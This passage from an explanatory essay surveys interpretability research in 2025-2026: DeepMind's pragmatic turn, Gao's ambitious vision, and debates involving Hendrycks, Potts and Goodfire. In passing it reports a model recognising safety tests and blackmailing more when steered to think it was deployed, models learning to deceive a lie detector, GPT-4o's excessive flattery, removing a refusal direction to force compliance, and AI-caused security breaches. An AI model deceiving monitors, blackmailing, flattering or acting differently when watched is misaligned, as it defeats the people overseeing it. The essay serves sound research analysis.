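DeepMind's researchers think a task can test understanding directly. One such task is the auditing game in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Another is predicting a model's behaviour. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply, and in the team's experiments it did. The prediction shouldn't rely only on interpretability's own concepts. If a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often a model resorts to blackmail, that is stronger evidence than a feature whose label mentions testing.

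Some critics warn against this combination. Interpretability tools take more work than prompting or fine-tuning, and if all of them are judged on the same score, the tools that survive will be the ones that raise it, whether or not they explain anything. Researchers would gradually come to count a higher score as learning something about the model. They could end up improving the score more slowly than ordinary engineers do, without an ordinary scientist's freedom to find out how the model works. These critics want each project to commit to one aim or the other. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly supports them, because subtracting a vector exposed a misleading safety result but explained little about how the model recognises tests. The DeepMind team accepts that this work used the model's internals but wasn't interpretability, and doesn't mind, since its aim is safety.

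Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, gave a different answer in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece published a few days after DeepMind's announcement. He agreed that a field needs feedback but argued that ambitious work already has it. Researchers can write an explanation of when each feature activates, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model becomes. They can also alter everything that should be irrelevant if a proposed circuit is correct, and check whether the behaviour persists.

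Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress. He admits that the measures create a bad incentive, because a paper that adopts a stricter one may look no more impressive than an older paper, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour. As evidence of progress, he compares his team's circuits with the one from Wang and colleagues, which contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

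The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with artificial data supports DeepMind's distrust of reconstruction scores. But a task can test understanding without being useful. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that models would miscount brackets, which was a good test of their explanation even though few people need to know about that error. The DeepMind team's rules allow such predictions, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Tasks that look useful can also mislead. The DeepMind team notes that some solutions to the 2025 auditing game amounted to "a fancy semantic search" of the training data, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

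Jack Lindsey, whose five-person team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, uses tasks mainly as a final check. That project began when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed more often. If they had set out to increase blackmail, they would have learned nothing about test awareness from the result. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to explore further to understand what was happening. The DeepMind team credits Lindsey's group with unusually good taste, but points out that it is among the first to examine each new Anthropic model, where there is much to find. Most researchers lack that access, and DeepMind intends its time limits for them.

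### Is partial understanding enough?

The DeepMind team thinks a network has some legible structure that drives its main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks interpretability has succeeded by studying the legible part, and is willing to leave the rest unexplained. Gao compares this to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer quickly discovers wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed making.

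Gao also expects the most capable AI to look very different from today's models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers who understood the reasons would have a better idea of which changes might break it. He accepts that fully understanding a network may be impossible, but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify trying.

One reader replied that the goal was unattainable because a model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. Even to answer a single question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changed the answer. The reader added that if the aim is only a more reliable answer, it's unclear why anyone should call it ambitious. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that partial methods can only achieve so much. Once developers use a warning signal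 to decide what to train, they encourage models that don't set it off. Cundy and Gleave's experiment, in which some models learned to deceive without triggering a lie detector, shows that this can happen.

Anthropic's leaders have made a similar case. In 2023 Olah described the work on superposition as laying a foundation, and Amodei wants a check-up of models that could reveal a wide range of faults. Researchers cannot easily set a proxy task for a fault that nobody has thought of. Amodei also has commercial reasons, according to *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, a reader's notes on his essay. In fields such as finance and healthcare, the law can require explanations that current models cannot give.

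Researchers need to understand less to find a fault than to rule one out. A single steering vector was enough to show that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading. But suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's feature for risky code would also have removed a cause of refusal, and METR did not think Anthropic's evidence could rule out misalignment.

### Was the programme a mistake from the start?

Hendrycks, a long-time sceptic, commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to thank Nanda for changing course openly when "most people pivot quietly". He also called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He said the mechanistic approach had stayed dominant for so long because of a culture of "genius worship", and gave Olah as his example. Many readers disagreed, which surprised him. Hendrycks had a stake in the question, since he helped write *Representation Engineering*, which proposed a rival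 approach.

His doubts about practical value have held up well in comparisons with simple baselines. The claim that anyone could have foreseen the outcome is harder to defend. His own 2022 rating of the field's tractability had proved too low, and the DeepMind team says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about autoencoders with any confidence without trying them on tasks. Many researchers did follow Anthropic's work on autoencoders, but they may have done so simply because the results looked promising, rather than because of the field's culture.

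Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, had answered the sceptics in August 2025, before DeepMind's announcement, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, and he wrote the piece for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire had organised. To those who think that networks are too complicated to understand, he replied that biologists study systems they didn't build and aren't discouraged. To those who think that analysis never improves models, he offered a list of cases. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of seeing what a network responds to and found a better design for an image classifier. He also included the research that led to better ways of representing word order, which helped models to handle very long texts, though that example counts only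 if interpretability includes nearly any careful study of how networks behave.

Potts conceded that he had no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it from the model's answers, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit to fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still support interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

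The next month, Anthropic's tests did fail when Sonnet 4.5 recognised them. Interpretability then provided something close to the success story that Potts had been missing. He had also advised the field to diversify away from safety. The proposed marker for Alzheimer's disease and the chess concepts from AlphaZero support that advice, since neither depended on a safety argument.

### Where people and money went in 2026

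There was no obvious mass move away from ambitious work after DeepMind changed direction. Later in December 2025, DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. There are no reliable figures on how many researchers changed direction, so the best evidence comes from a few companies.

Goodfire reported in *Announcing Our $50M Series A* (2025) that it had raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors. The company says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at DeepMind and OpenAI. Its long-term plan, set out in *Intentional Design* (2026), is to use interpretability to shape what models learn during training. Goodfire says it isn't attached to any particular technique, which is close to DeepMind's attitude, but its goal is more like the deliberate design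 that Olah hoped for in 2019.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). That summer, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI had therefore discussed buying one of its own independent assessors. The scheme's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

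The interest in Goodfire seems to have come partly from a practical need to explain incidents, as the DeepMind team would have expected. But Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and Cammarata strongly supports studying whole networks.

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had chosen the wrong problem because it had misread its early evidence. He now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars detects a V shape that they share. He attributes much of the confusion in the network's last layer to design faults and weak tools. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he found that 99 to 100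 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, the field spent years building autoencoders to untangle networks that it could have studied directly, as *Zoom In* had recommended.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and some earlier evidence is against it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood units in newer image classifiers slightly less well than those in InceptionV1. Other researchers have also been cautious, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how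 the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not change his overall view. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on current language models soon.
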